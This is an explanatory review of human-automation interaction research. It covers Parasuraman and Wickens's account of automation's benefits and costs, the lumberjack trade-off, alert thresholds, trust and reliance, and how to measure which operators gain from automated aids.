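# Individual differences in human-automation interaction: Parasuraman and Wickens's account and the prediction of who benefits from automation

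## How people work with automation, and how their performance is measured

Human-automation interaction is the study of how people use, supervise and take over from machines that do part of their work. Most of the field's findings are averages, such as how much a certain kind of automation speeds people up or makes them less attentive. But operators with the same aid do not all benefit equally, and some overlook its mistakes more often than others do. In 2008 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens summarized three decades of research on how automation affects human performance. Their account, which relies on a few concepts, measures and laboratory tasks, can serve as a starting point for predicting who benefits.

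One experiment with a simulated air traffic sector contains nearly all of them. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students monitor a map on which about eight aircraft at a time flew along fixed paths. Each student accepted aircraft into the sector, handed them off as they left, and watched for conflicts, meaning pairs on course to pass within five nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. To find a conflict, a student had to project two flight paths forward. For half of the students, software highlighted every pair flying at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student judged which pairs would really conflict. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts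 over an hour and a half, and nothing on the screen changed when they did.

### From doing the task to supervising it

Automation is technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes that a person could otherwise handle. The core of that definition comes from John Lee and Katrina See. Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020) adopt it for the US Air Force in *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*.

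When people hand over part of a task to automation, they change how they do the whole task, as Janssen, Donker and colleagues explain in *History and future of human-automation interaction* (2019). Lisanne Bainbridge wrote of this "irony of automation" in 1983. For example, designers meant driver assistance to free drivers' attention for the traffic, but drivers with these systems were more likely to do things unrelated to driving, and they understood the traffic less well.

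When a process is automated, the person's job becomes largely supervision. The engineer Thomas Sheridan used the term "supervisory control" for an arrangement in which an operator controls a physical process through a computer. Brady and colleagues expect that as more military work takes this form, operators will do more monitoring for rare, unpredictable faults. They also expect operators to switch more often between streams of information, because one person can now be responsible for many tasks at once. Better automation may not make monitoring easier, since its errors are less frequent and tend to be more complex.

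### What automation can take over

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the usual classification of the functions a machine can perform for a person: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In air traffic control, for example, software could pick out the aircraft that need attention, calculate where two of them will be in five minutes, recommend a change of altitude, or send the instruction.

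Each function can be automated at a higher or lower level, depending on how much authority the machine has. At a low level, decision software lists the options. At a higher level it recommends one, and at a still higher level it carries out its choice unless the operator objects. The degree of automation rises with both the machine's authority and how late in the sequence of functions it acts. In the students' sector, the resolving software had a higher degree of automation than the highlighting software.

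Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divide control differently, into monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Jamieson and Skraaning accept a more basic objection, that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex real systems. Degrees of automation can also only be ranked. Resolving ranks above highlighting, for example, but there is no unit for measuring the difference.

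### Performance, workload and awareness

Routine performance is how well the work goes while the automation functions correctly, and failure performance is how well it goes when the automation is wrong or stops. An aid can improve routine performance but worsen failure performance, and averaging the two would hide this.

When automation fails, the operator has to return to manual control, which means noticing the failure and doing by hand what the machine did not. Griffiths and colleagues measured the share of conflicts missed by the software that each student resolved, and the time taken to resolve them. Students with the resolving software were about 12 seconds slower than students with the highlighting software, but the share resolved did not reliably differ. Response time covers only the conflicts that a student resolved, so someone who overlooks the hard ones can look quick. With six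 failures per person, a single lapse changes the accuracy score by 17 percentage points. The study also left out routine conflict detection, so it can show who coped with failure but not who gained from the software when it worked.

Automation is also supposed to change mental workload. In 1988, Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* defined workload as the cost to a human operator of reaching a particular level of performance. On this definition, workload arises from the task, the circumstances and the operator's skills and perceptions together, so two people doing identical work can have different workloads.

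The NASA-TLX questionnaire is still the usual measure of workload. After a task, the operator rates six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well the task went. In the original procedure, the operator also compares the six in all 15 possible pairs and picks the one in each pair that is more relevant to workload as he or she understands it. An item's weight is the number of times it is picked. If an operator picks time pressure in all five of its pairs, its rating gets 5/15 of the weight in the overall score. Many researchers now skip the weighting and average the six ratings. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared the two methods. The simple average was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others, and equally sensitive in the rest.

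Hart and Staveland introduced the weights because people mean different things by "workload". One person may rate how hard the task was, and another how hard he tried. They wanted a scale that responded to differences between tasks and was "relatively insensitive to individual differences among subjects". This suits a comparison of two cockpits but makes it harder to compare two pilots, since a difference between their scores may reflect a difference in load or only in how they use the scale. There is also no agreed score that marks overload, and Hart thought in 2006 that such a "redline" was a long way off. Ratings can also diverge from performance. An operator may do well only through effort that nobody could sustain, or find an apparently undemanding watch exhausting because it is dull.

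Situation awareness is an operator's understanding of what matters in the task environment and how it may change. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what they will do next. A student who has seen two aircraft but has not realised that their paths will cross has reached only the first level. Experimenters often measure situation awareness by interrupting the task to ask questions about the current situation. In the studies that Hart surveyed, it was sometimes positively correlated with workload, sometimes negatively correlated and sometimes uncorrelated.

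### Trust, misuse and disuse

Lee and See defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. People don't always act in line with this attitude. In an example from Brady and colleagues, an operator thinks an aid is mediocre but depends on it anyway because the task is too hard for her or she has too much else to do. Another operator may believe the aid is good but still override it because he is confident in his own skill. Researchers therefore separately record what operators do when the automation gives no alert (reliance) and when it gives one (compliance). Trust helps when it is calibrated to what the automation can actually do, so more trust is not better in itself.

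In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley set out what became the standard terms for how people use automation and how that goes wrong. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. A student who no longer looks at pairs that the software has left unhighlighted is misusing it. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, and false alarms are a common cause. When real dangers are rare, most alarms can be false even if the system misses nothing. If one event in a hundred is dangerous, and an alarm catches every danger but also sounds for 5% of harmless events, about five alarms in six will be false. An operator who stops responding is then drawing a reasonable conclusion from experience. Abuse is the automation of a function by designers or managers without regard to how it affects the people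 left in charge. Parasuraman and Riley also noted that large individual differences make it hard to predict who will use automation.

### The laboratory tasks

Much of the evidence comes from four kinds of simulation. The Multi-Attribute Task Battery is a computer program that simulates a pilot's tasks. Participants keep a drifting marker on target (tracking), watch gauges for faults (monitoring), balance fuel between tanks and answer radio calls. The experimenter can automate one task and leave the rest to the participant, or vary how many tasks run at once. In *Mental Workload in Neuropsychology*, for example, participants did the tracking alone and then together with the monitoring. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, used a similar flight task in which the automation failed only once. More people caught the failure when it occurred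 in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than when it occurred in the last ten.

Air traffic control simulations range from simplified sectors for students to close copies of real ones. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026) uses a realistic simulation, with more than fifteen aircraft at a time and up to three simultaneous conflicts. It has successive phases of high automation, ordinary tools and malfunctioning automation.

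In studies of unmanned vehicles, one operator oversees several robots or drones, often with a software agent that helps plan their routes. The operator edits routes and searches incoming images for targets, and the experimenter scores both tasks and the operator's situation awareness. Command-and-control studies use a narrower task, in which the participant matches enemy targets with friendly units under time pressure. A decision aid recommends a pairing, which is wrong on some trials. The underlying data stay on the screen, so participants have the information they need to reject a wrong recommendation.

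### Reading the numbers

A correlation describes how closely two measures are related across people, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. By a common convention, which Griffiths and colleagues follow, 0.10 is weak, 0.30 moderate and 0.50 strong. These labels can make a correlation sound more predictive than it is. If a memory test correlates at 0.30 with performance and both follow a bell curve, a person in the top half on the test has about a 60% chance of being in the top half on performance, compared with 50% by chance. At a correlation of 0.50, this rises to about 67%.

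A trait and a kind of automation interact when the trait matters more with that kind than with another. Suppose that people with good memories catch five of six missed conflicts with either highlighting or resolving software, while people with poor memories catch four with the highlighting software and two with the resolving software. The gap between the groups is one conflict with the highlighting software and three with the resolving software, and the interaction is the difference between those gaps. Researchers have to test that difference directly, and it isn't enough to show that a predictor is statistically significant in one condition but not in the other. When Griffiths and colleagues analysed their two groups separately, rising fatigue predicted missed conflicts with the highlighting software but not with the resolving software. The joint analysis did not support an interaction,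 because letting the effect of fatigue differ between the groups did not improve the prediction.

Results from single studies of this size are also unreliable. The experiment in which students used the resolving software repeated an earlier one by the same group, again with 102 people, but the earlier effects of trust and fatigue did not reappear. A meta-analysis addresses this problem by averaging the results of many studies, usually giving larger studies more weight, and checking how much the results vary around that average. Brady and colleagues did this for correlations between personal characteristics and performance with automation. The main limitation of the method, which they encountered, is that researchers measure something like multitasking in so many ways that their results are hard to combine.

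The last distinction is between a trait, which is lasting, and a state, which is temporary, such as fatigue or momentary workload. The students rated their workload every three minutes on a ten-point scale, so Griffiths and colleagues could compare each student both with the others and with his or her own average. Students who reported a higher workload than their peers throughout were no worse at catching missed conflicts. But a student whose workload rose one point above his or her own average was 1.75 times less likely to resolve the next missed conflict. About 63% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in response time was within persons, from one failure to the next. Some of that is surely noise or the difficulty of particular conflicts. Differences between people account for the rest, and even those need not be traits. A student who is more tired than everyone else for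 a whole session may only have slept badly, so a second session on another day is needed to tell traits from states.

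## Parasuraman and Wickens's account of automation's benefits and costs

In their 2008 article, *Humans: Still Vital After All These Years of Automation*, Parasuraman and Wickens discussed what designers could learn from research on the stages and levels of automation, on how operators depend on alerts, and on adaptive automation, which takes over more or less of the work as conditions change. The article's abstract mentions trust, workload and situation awareness as things that designers influence when they choose how much to automate or how readily an alarm sounds, but it names no operator traits. The account describes automation's average effects on people, so its implications for individuals must be inferred.

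### Stages and levels

Parasuraman and Wickens concluded that automating the analysis of information has different benefits and costs from automating decisions, and that designers should consider both. The 2000 model divides automation into four functions, called stages, each of which can have different levels of authority. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) illustrates the stages and levels with a collision-avoidance aid for pilots. At the information stage, a low-level aid displays all the nearby aircraft, and a high-level aid displays only the one most likely to be a threat. At the decision stage, a high-level aid orders a climb and may also carry it out.

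A pilot who has to choose a manoeuvre must look at the traffic first. If the aid chooses, the pilot can stop looking, and usually nothing bad happens. Wickens thinks this complacency is one reason people lose situation awareness as the degree of automation rises. Another is the generation effect, in which people remember actions they came up with themselves better than actions that someone or something else chose. So even a pilot who is still watching may not understand what the aircraft is doing. After years of this, manual skills can fade too.

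Wickens uses the term "lumberjack effect" for the expected tradeoff in which a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. Performance should suffer most at the first, unexpected failure.

Wickens and his colleagues found this pattern with a simulated robotic arm like those astronauts operate. Participants used three camera views to bring the arm to a target without hitting anything. They steered it by hand, steered it with an orange line that showed the right path, or supervised an autopilot that followed the line. They practised for several hours with perfect automation and then completed six trials without a fault. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed. Participants using the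 autopilot performed best in routine trials but worst when the automation failed. The line alone helped in routine trials and did little harm when it was wrong. The experiment can compare types of automation but not individual people, because each participant faced only one failure, and one who hit the table may have been careless or just unlucky.

The broadest evidence for the lumberjack effect is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues. They collected 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, and ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by result. They calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if every increase in automation came with a better result and −1 if every increase came with a worse one. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine performance (16 experiments), −0.34 for performance when automation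 failed (nine experiments), and −0.29 for situation awareness. Workload tended to fall as automation increased, but results varied, and it clearly rose in two studies.

These figures show how consistently results improved or worsened, not by how much. Onnasch and colleagues used ranks because few of the studies reported effect sizes, and they counted statistically nonsignificant differences as ties. The participants were students in all but four of the experiments.

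The pattern was much stronger in the six experiments that compared support for understanding a situation with support for choosing an action, where the average correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for failure performance. This fits the generation effect, since people stop choosing actions for themselves when automation begins to support that choice. But Onnasch and colleagues found this by searching the finished results for patterns, and six experiments are few. It's a good hypothesis for new experiments to test, and it gives designers who worry about failures some reason to leave part of the decision to the operator.

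### Whether the trade-off is inevitable

Onnasch and colleagues, including Wickens, found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without costs. But in Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues' *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (2013), Wickens argued that good design can avoid the costs, and called the trade-offs "far from inevitable". He cited an earlier analysis in which he and others found that more automation could improve routine performance without necessarily worsening the response to failure. He suggested that designers might help operators respond to failures by making displays easy to understand, teaching operators how the automation works, and training them to expect the unexpected.

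In a 2021 lecture, Wickens described a test of the first idea that combined two experiments by Fitri Trapsilawati. The 48 participants, all with air traffic control experience, used an aid that recommended how to resolve conflicts. After several blocks of perfect advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent an aircraft into the path of another. Controllers normally see traffic from above, so an error involving altitude is hard to spot. Half of the participants also had a side view that showed altitudes. Their performance dropped much less at the first failure than that of the other participants, whose performance dropped sharply. They also did slightly better in routine performance and knew more about the traffic when questioned.

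That supports the idea that people cope badly with failures partly because they cannot see the information the automation is using, a problem a designer can fix. But as Wickens acknowledged, the experiments did not include a failure of less advanced automation, so they cannot show whether the side view removed the trade-off by making failures of decision automation no more harmful to performance than those of the less advanced kind.

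A more radical objection is that the trade-off may not exist in complex work at all. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested it with expert operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator, where software helped them run test procedures with varying degrees of automation. When a valve failed to close, operators with more automation did no worse, and their situation awareness was better on the measure used. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

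Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is degree of automation) that the valve that failed was part of the plant, and that the software kept working. An aid that helps people manage faults, and does not itself break down, could well improve their response to a fault. Jamieson and Skraaning also did not measure routine performance, and they had only eight crews in each condition, which may be too few to detect a difference. Their test of situation awareness measured whether operators knew which readings mattered, but not whether they knew the current values. The operators also reported feeling more out of the loop at higher degrees of automation.

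In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered these criticisms and kept their sceptical conclusion. The point about the valve is still serious, because the model predicts what happens when the automation fails. But accepting this point only removes a piece of evidence against the trade-off in complex work, without adding any in its favour. Wickens and colleagues accepted that the evidence on complex work was ambiguous. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had welcomed models that include teamwork. Teamwork matters for predictions about individuals too, since one member of a control-room crew may catch what another overlooks.

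### How an alert's threshold affects trust

An alert can sound when there is no danger (a false alarm) or stay silent when there is one (a miss). Designers trade one error against the other by setting a threshold.

Conflict-alert software might give each pair of aircraft a score for how likely they are to conflict. Because its forecasts are imperfect, some safe pairs score higher than some pairs that will conflict. The designer chooses the threshold score above which the alert sounds. Lowering the threshold catches more conflicts but produces more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Only better data or better forecasts can reduce missed conflicts and false alarms at the same time.

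Suppose the software scores 10,000 pairs, of which 100 will conflict. The scores of the safe pairs follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of the conflicting pairs follow a curve of the same width with an average of 3, so the software separates the two groups rather well. The table shows the results for three thresholds.

| Threshold | Conflicts caught | Conflicts missed | False alarms | Alerts that are right | Silences that are right | All cases that are right |
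|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 2 | 1,571 | 6% | 99.98% | 84% |
| 2 | 84 | 16 | 225 | 27% | 99.8% | 98% |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 13 | 79% | 99.5% | 99% |

At the lowest threshold the alert catches nearly every conflict, but only about one alert in 17 is genuine because conflicts are rare. The rarity of real dangers also explains the false alarms that lead to disuse. If *b* is the base rate (the share of pairs that will conflict), *h* the share of conflicts that set off the alert, and *f* the share of safe pairs that do, then the share of alerts that are genuine is *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*). Here that is (0.01 × 0.977) / (0.01 × 0.977 + 0.99 × 0.159), or about 0.06. If 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs were going to conflict, 41% of alerts at the same threshold would be genuine. An alert can therefore perform well in a test where danger is common and still be wrong most of the time in service.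 Parasuraman and Riley blamed many false alarms on designers who set thresholds without considering the base rate.

A low threshold can be justified. In this example, the threshold of 1 minimizes the expected harm if a missed conflict is about 440 times as bad as a false alarm, while the threshold of 3 does so if the two errors are about equally bad. For aircraft, the first assumption is surely closer to the truth. But the calculation also assumes that the operator responds to every alert, and an operator who has had 16 false alarms for each real one may not.

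Joachim Meyer, who introduced the distinction between compliance and reliance, worked out how a rational operator would behave. Compliance should depend on how often alerts are right, and reliance on how often silence is right. A false alert wastes some of the operator's time. After several, she may finish what she is doing before she checks, and later she may not check at all, so she responds late to a real alert or misses it. After a conflict that the software missed, she can no longer assume that silence means safety, so she starts to scan the traffic herself. That helps her catch the next miss but takes time away from her other tasks. Lost compliance should therefore mostly harm the task that the alert supports, while lost reliance should mostly harm the other tasks.

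Operators do not keep compliance and reliance so separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether false alarms are worse than misses. In work they published the next year, misses reduced only reliance, but false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance. The drop in reliance after false alarms does not follow from the arithmetic, since the threshold with the most false alarms in the table is also the one whose silence is most trustworthy. Perhaps people who have heard many false alarms conclude that the system is bad.

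In the 2008 article, Parasuraman and Wickens treated reliance and compliance as reflecting two components of trust, both of which depend on the designer's threshold. A single trust score can therefore hide important differences. Two operators may give an alerting system the same middling rating, although one ignores its alarms and relaxes when it is silent, while the other answers every alarm and keeps checking in between. The first would be slow to respond to real alarms, and the second would have less time for other tasks.

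### How often an aid has to be right

In 2007, Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of experiments with imperfect diagnostic aids and estimated that people do worse with an aid than without one when its reliability falls below roughly 70%. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, cite 70–75%, and Wickens used 75% in 2021, so the threshold is only a rough guide.

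According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people depend less on an aid as it becomes less accurate, but they may still depend on it when it is less than about 75% accurate and they would do better to ignore it. They also fail to get the full benefit of good aids. If an aid is more accurate than the person, the two together usually do better than the person alone but worse than the person would by always following the aid.

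The threshold is of little use for judging a particular aid, because how often an aid is right depends heavily on the base rate. In the aircraft example, the software is right in 84% of cases when it misses 2 conflicts and in 99% when it misses 50. Software that never sounded an alert would also be right in 99% of cases. A single threshold also doesn't suit every operator. An aid that is right 75% of the time is more useful to someone who is right 60% of the time alone than to someone who is right 90% of the time.

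Even an aid above the threshold may bring little benefit. Zhang and colleagues had 36 students judge whether shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse. The students worked alone, with an aid that was right 82% of the time, and with one that was right 50% of the time. They took longer to reach correct answers with the 50% aid than alone. The 82% aid did not significantly change their overall speed, though it compared more favourably with working alone on hard shapes than on easy ones. Wrong suggestions from either aid slowed them down.

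Zhang and colleagues excluded four of the 36 students from the analysis. When the better aid was wrong about a hard shape, these four were right less than half of the time, and the researchers took this to mean that they were not engaging with the task. That may be true, but they could also have been the students most inclined to follow wrong advice. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of average effects, but researchers studying individual differences would need to find out which explanation was right.

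### Adaptive automation

With adaptive automation, the division of labour between person and machine changes during the work. For example, a system might estimate the operator's workload, take over a task when the load gets too high and hand it back when it drops. In principle, this relieves the operator at busy times without leaving her to watch passively for hours, so she keeps some practice at the task and has a reason to keep looking at it.

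In *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, Parasuraman wrote that experiments had confirmed some of these benefits, with adaptive automation at least partly reducing uneven workload, complacency and the loss of situation awareness. He and Wickens had left open in 2008 whether the operator or the system should decide when to change the division of labour. Operators who decide have one more thing to think about when they are busiest, while those who leave it to the system may not notice when it has handed a task back to them.

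A system that decides when to help also needs a way to tell how the operator is doing. In the same article, the psychologist Glenn Wilson pointed out that this is hardest where automation has already taken over most of the work, because an operator who is only monitoring does very little that the system can observe. Researchers have therefore turned to signals from the brain, heart and eyes. They train a classifier, a program that sorts these signals into states such as high and low workload, and use its output to trigger help. If the classifier is wrong, help can come at a bad moment and add to the load. Researchers can train it on data from the operator who will use it or from a group of similar operators. This choice is one of the few places where the account has to allow for differences between people, and it leads to the idea of fitting automation to individuals.

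### What the account implies about individuals

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named trust, workload and risk among the influences on whether people use automation. They also wrote that "large individual differences make prediction of automation use difficult." Predicting who will use automation is different from predicting who will perform better with it, because someone may use an aid constantly and do worse as a result. Parasuraman later studied whether genes explain some of the differences between operators.

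The 2008 account suggests that traits should matter most when automation fails, when it makes decisions, and when workload is high. These are inferences from the mechanisms in the account, not findings that Parasuraman and Wickens presented, and evidence about individual operators could contradict any of them.

When an aid is right, an operator who follows it gets a good result whether her memory is excellent or poor, so working automation should narrow the differences in people's performance. When the aid is wrong, she has to notice the error, understand the situation and find her own solution, all of which draw on attention, memory and skill. Traits should therefore predict performance better when the aid fails than when it works. This won't hold if a failure is so obvious that everyone catches it, or so well hidden that nobody does. It also may not hold if many operators reject good advice,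 because their willingness to trust the aid would then affect routine performance too.

The inference about decisions depends on how much the job requires people to look. Software that only highlights aircraft leaves the operator to judge each pair, so she has to keep examining the traffic. When the software makes the decision, examining the traffic becomes optional, and whether she still does it depends more on her habits, her trust and her ability to concentrate on a quiet screen. The correlation of −0.90 in the meta-analysis concerns averages, so it doesn't support this inference. If automated decisions made every operator 20% worse at handling failures, the average decline would be large and traits would explain none of it. To test the inference, researchers have to look for an interaction between a trait and the kind of automation.

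When workload is low, an operator can check every recommendation, even if she is slow. When she has several tasks to do at once, she can check only if she has capacity to spare, and people differ in how much they have. Zhang and colleagues note that people often depend on flawed automation to save capacity for other tasks. The effect of traits probably doesn't keep growing with workload, because under extreme load nobody can check anything. Traits may matter most when the work is demanding but still manageable. Because automation often reduces workload, it may help most the people who would otherwise be overloaded. If so, the operators who gain most while the automation works could also cope worst when it fails.

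## What it means for one operator to benefit more than another

People who ask which operators do well with automation may be asking one of three questions. An employer filling a post wants to know who will perform best with the automation. A manager deciding who should get an aid wants to know whose work it would improve most. Someone responsible for safety wants to know who copes best when the automation is wrong. Studies often don't separate these questions, although the same person can rank high by one standard and low by another.

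Which operators benefit more from automation can depend on how benefit is measured. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) reports an experiment in which 160 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, first alone and then with a simulated recognition system that was right 95% of the time. Average accuracy rose from 82% to 91%. People who were more accurate alone also tended to be more accurate with the aid (a correlation of +0.37), but they tended to improve less (−0.73). The 130 people who said beforehand that they trusted the system improved by a median of 10 points, and the 30 who did not by about 6. On the two pairs that the system got wrong, however, the trusting group averaged 1.06 right answers and the distrustful group 1.33, although both had averaged about 1.55 on similar pairs without the aid. This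 comparison was unplanned and relied on only two pairs per person. If it holds up, trust increased people's overall gains but made them worse at catching the system's errors.

Operators can also benefit equally from an aid while it works but perform differently when it fails. In Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues' *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (2012), two genetic groups were equally accurate when a decision aid was right but differed in accuracy when it was wrong.

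### A model of taking advice

A small illustrative model helps explain these patterns. Suppose an aid is right with probability *R* and an operator working alone is right with probability *m*. She adopts the aid's answer unchecked with probability *d*, and otherwise gives her own. Her accuracy with the aid is *dR* + (1 − *d*)*m*. Subtracting *m* gives her benefit, *d*(*R* − *m*).

How much an operator benefits from an aid depends on how much more accurate it is than she is and how often she defers to it. If the aid is less accurate than she is, it makes her performance worse, and more so the more she defers. The threshold for harm is therefore her own accuracy rather than a fixed level of about 70%.

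The table shows four operators with an aid that is right 80% of the time.

| Operator | Alone | Adopts right advice | Adopts wrong advice | With the aid | Benefit | When the aid is right | When the aid is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 60% | 50% | 50% | 70% | +10 | 80% | 30% |
| Stronger | 90% | 50% | 50% | 85% | −5 | 95% | 45% |
| Weaker, more deferential | 60% | 80% | 80% | 76% | +16 | 92% | 12% |
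| Weaker, selective | 60% | 70% | 30% | 79% | +19 | 88% | 42% |

If both operators defer to the aid equally, the stronger one does better than the weaker one both overall and when the aid fails, but she would do even better without it. Which operator suffers less from the aid's errors depends on the measure. When the aid is wrong, the stronger operator scores 45% and the weaker one 30%, but the stronger operator has fallen 45 points from her unaided level, compared with 30 points for the weaker one. An employer would care about the score, while a researcher studying automation bias would care about the fall.

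In the model, the idea that traits should matter most when automation fails holds for deference but not for skill. The stronger operator leads the equally deferential weaker one by 15 points whether the aid is right or wrong. If the weaker operator defers 80% of the time instead of 50%, she gains 12 points when the aid is right and loses 18 when it is wrong. With the same change, the stronger operator gains 3 points and loses 27. Traits that affect how often people check an aid are therefore better candidates than general task ability for predicting performance when the aid fails.

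Some evidence supports both parts of the benefit formula. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of 420 papers on generative AI, found that the strongest predictor of how much AI improved people's performance was whether the AI or the human did better alone. People with AI far outperformed people alone when the AI was stronger, but not when the human was. This was an exploratory comparison between experiments, so other differences between the experiments may have contributed.

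In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed the answers of 1,621 people who had received fixed recommendations from an AI. Their deference to the AI varied by up to nearly as much as their judgement did. On every question that the AI got wrong, people who received its advice did worse than people who didn't, as the model implies. So a person's accuracy with one aid may be a poor guide to their accuracy with another that errs more often.

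The model does not fit every kind of help. Riedl and Weidmann also studied 667 people who answered questions alone and then in conversation with a chatbot. These people improved even on questions the chatbot could not solve, which they could not have done by adopting its answers. The model also assumes that an operator is as likely to be right when the aid is wrong as when it is right, but people and face-recognition software tend to make mistakes on the same pairs of faces. Finally, the model covers only one task, and an operator whose aid does not make her more accurate may still benefit if it gives her time for other work.

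### Telling right advice from wrong

The selective operator in the table gains more than the other weaker operators, though she is no better at the task, because she adopts 70% of the aid's right advice but only 30% of its wrong advice. Overall, she takes the aid's answer 62% of the time. Someone who took it equally often but indiscriminately would get about 72% of cases right, so selectivity accounts for about a third of her 19-point gain. Selectivity also leaves her much less exposed when the aid fails.

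*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow advice from how well they tell right advice from wrong. Overall accuracy does not distinguish between the two. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its verdict, while others also saw its reasons and its separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications. Those who saw more were more accurate (67% against 62%), but mostly because they agreed with the AI more often. They followed right advice more often (77% against 68%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35% against 44%). With an AI that was right half the time, the same change in behaviour would have left their accuracy almost unchanged.

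### Why a trait can predict performance but not gain

A test that predicts accuracy on an aided task doesn't necessarily predict who benefits more from the aid. Suppose that a memory test correlates at 0.40 with both aided and unaided accuracy, and that the two sets of accuracy scores are equally spread out. The test's correlation with the gain from the aid is then zero, because people with good memories outperform others by the same amount with the aid as without it.

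When aided and unaided scores have the same spread, a trait's correlation with the gain is (*a* − *u*) / √(2(1 − *r*)), where *a* and *u* are the trait's correlations with aided and unaided scores and *r* is the correlation between those scores. If the memory test correlates at 0.40 with aided accuracy and 0.20 with unaided accuracy, and *r* is 0.6, its correlation with the gain is about 0.22. An aid that narrows the differences between people can make this correlation negative. If the aid halves the spread of scores, the test correlates at 0.40 with both scores, and *r* is still 0.6, the correlation with the gain is about −0.25.

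In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) compared 140 radiologists' readings of chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates. Radiologists who made smaller errors without the AI generally made smaller errors with it too, but the size of their unaided errors did not reliably predict how much the AI helped them. A hospital could therefore use unaided skill to choose whom to hire for AI-assisted work, but not to decide which of its radiologists should have the AI.

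### The reliability of a gain

The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people and not measurement error. A gain combines the errors of two scores, while subtraction removes much of what the scores have in common. When the aided and unaided scores have equal variance, the reliability of the gain is

(mean reliability − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

where *r* is again the correlation between the two scores. To see why, set each variance to 1. The variance of the gain is then 2 − 2*r*. If the errors are independent, they add nothing to the correlation, so the real part of that variance is twice the mean reliability minus 2*r*. Dividing the real part by the total gives the formula. Two respectable tests with reliabilities of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6 produce a gain with a reliability of (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5.

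Half of the variation in those gains is error, which weakens their observed correlations with traits. A trait that truly correlates at 0.30 with the gain will appear to correlate at about 0.21, even if researchers measure the trait perfectly. To have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation, they would need about 170 people, rather than the 85 they would need if the gains were also measured without error.

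Because of such problems, some psychologists have advised against using gain scores at all. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, concedes that they can be reliable when the tests are good and people change by different amounts. *Beyond classical metrics* (2026) and similar work in psychology use "reliability" to mean how well a score distinguishes people, so if everyone gains exactly 10 points, the reliability of the gain is zero however precisely researchers measure it. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) describe a related problem in *The reliability paradox*. A task that affects nearly everyone in the same way is well suited to demonstrating an average effect but poor at ranking individuals. Many automation experiments were designed to demonstrate average effects, so their tasks may have this weakness.

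Instead of subtracting unaided from aided performance, researchers can predict aided performance from a trait and unaided performance together. With memory as the trait, they can test whether people with better memories do better with the aid than others who are equally good without it. This is a reasonable question, but it differs from whether people with better memories improve more when given the aid, and the two analyses can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data.

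### Ceilings and unlucky baselines

An operator who is right 90% of the time alone can gain at most 10 percentage points, so weaker operators may gain more simply because they have more room to improve. Suppose an aid raises one operator's accuracy from 60% to 70% and another's from 90% to 95%. The weaker operator gains twice as many points, but the aid removes only a quarter of her errors, compared with half of the stronger operator's. Points gained are the more useful measure for an organization that wants to reduce its total number of mistakes, while a researcher who wants to know who makes better use of the aid may prefer the share of errors removed.

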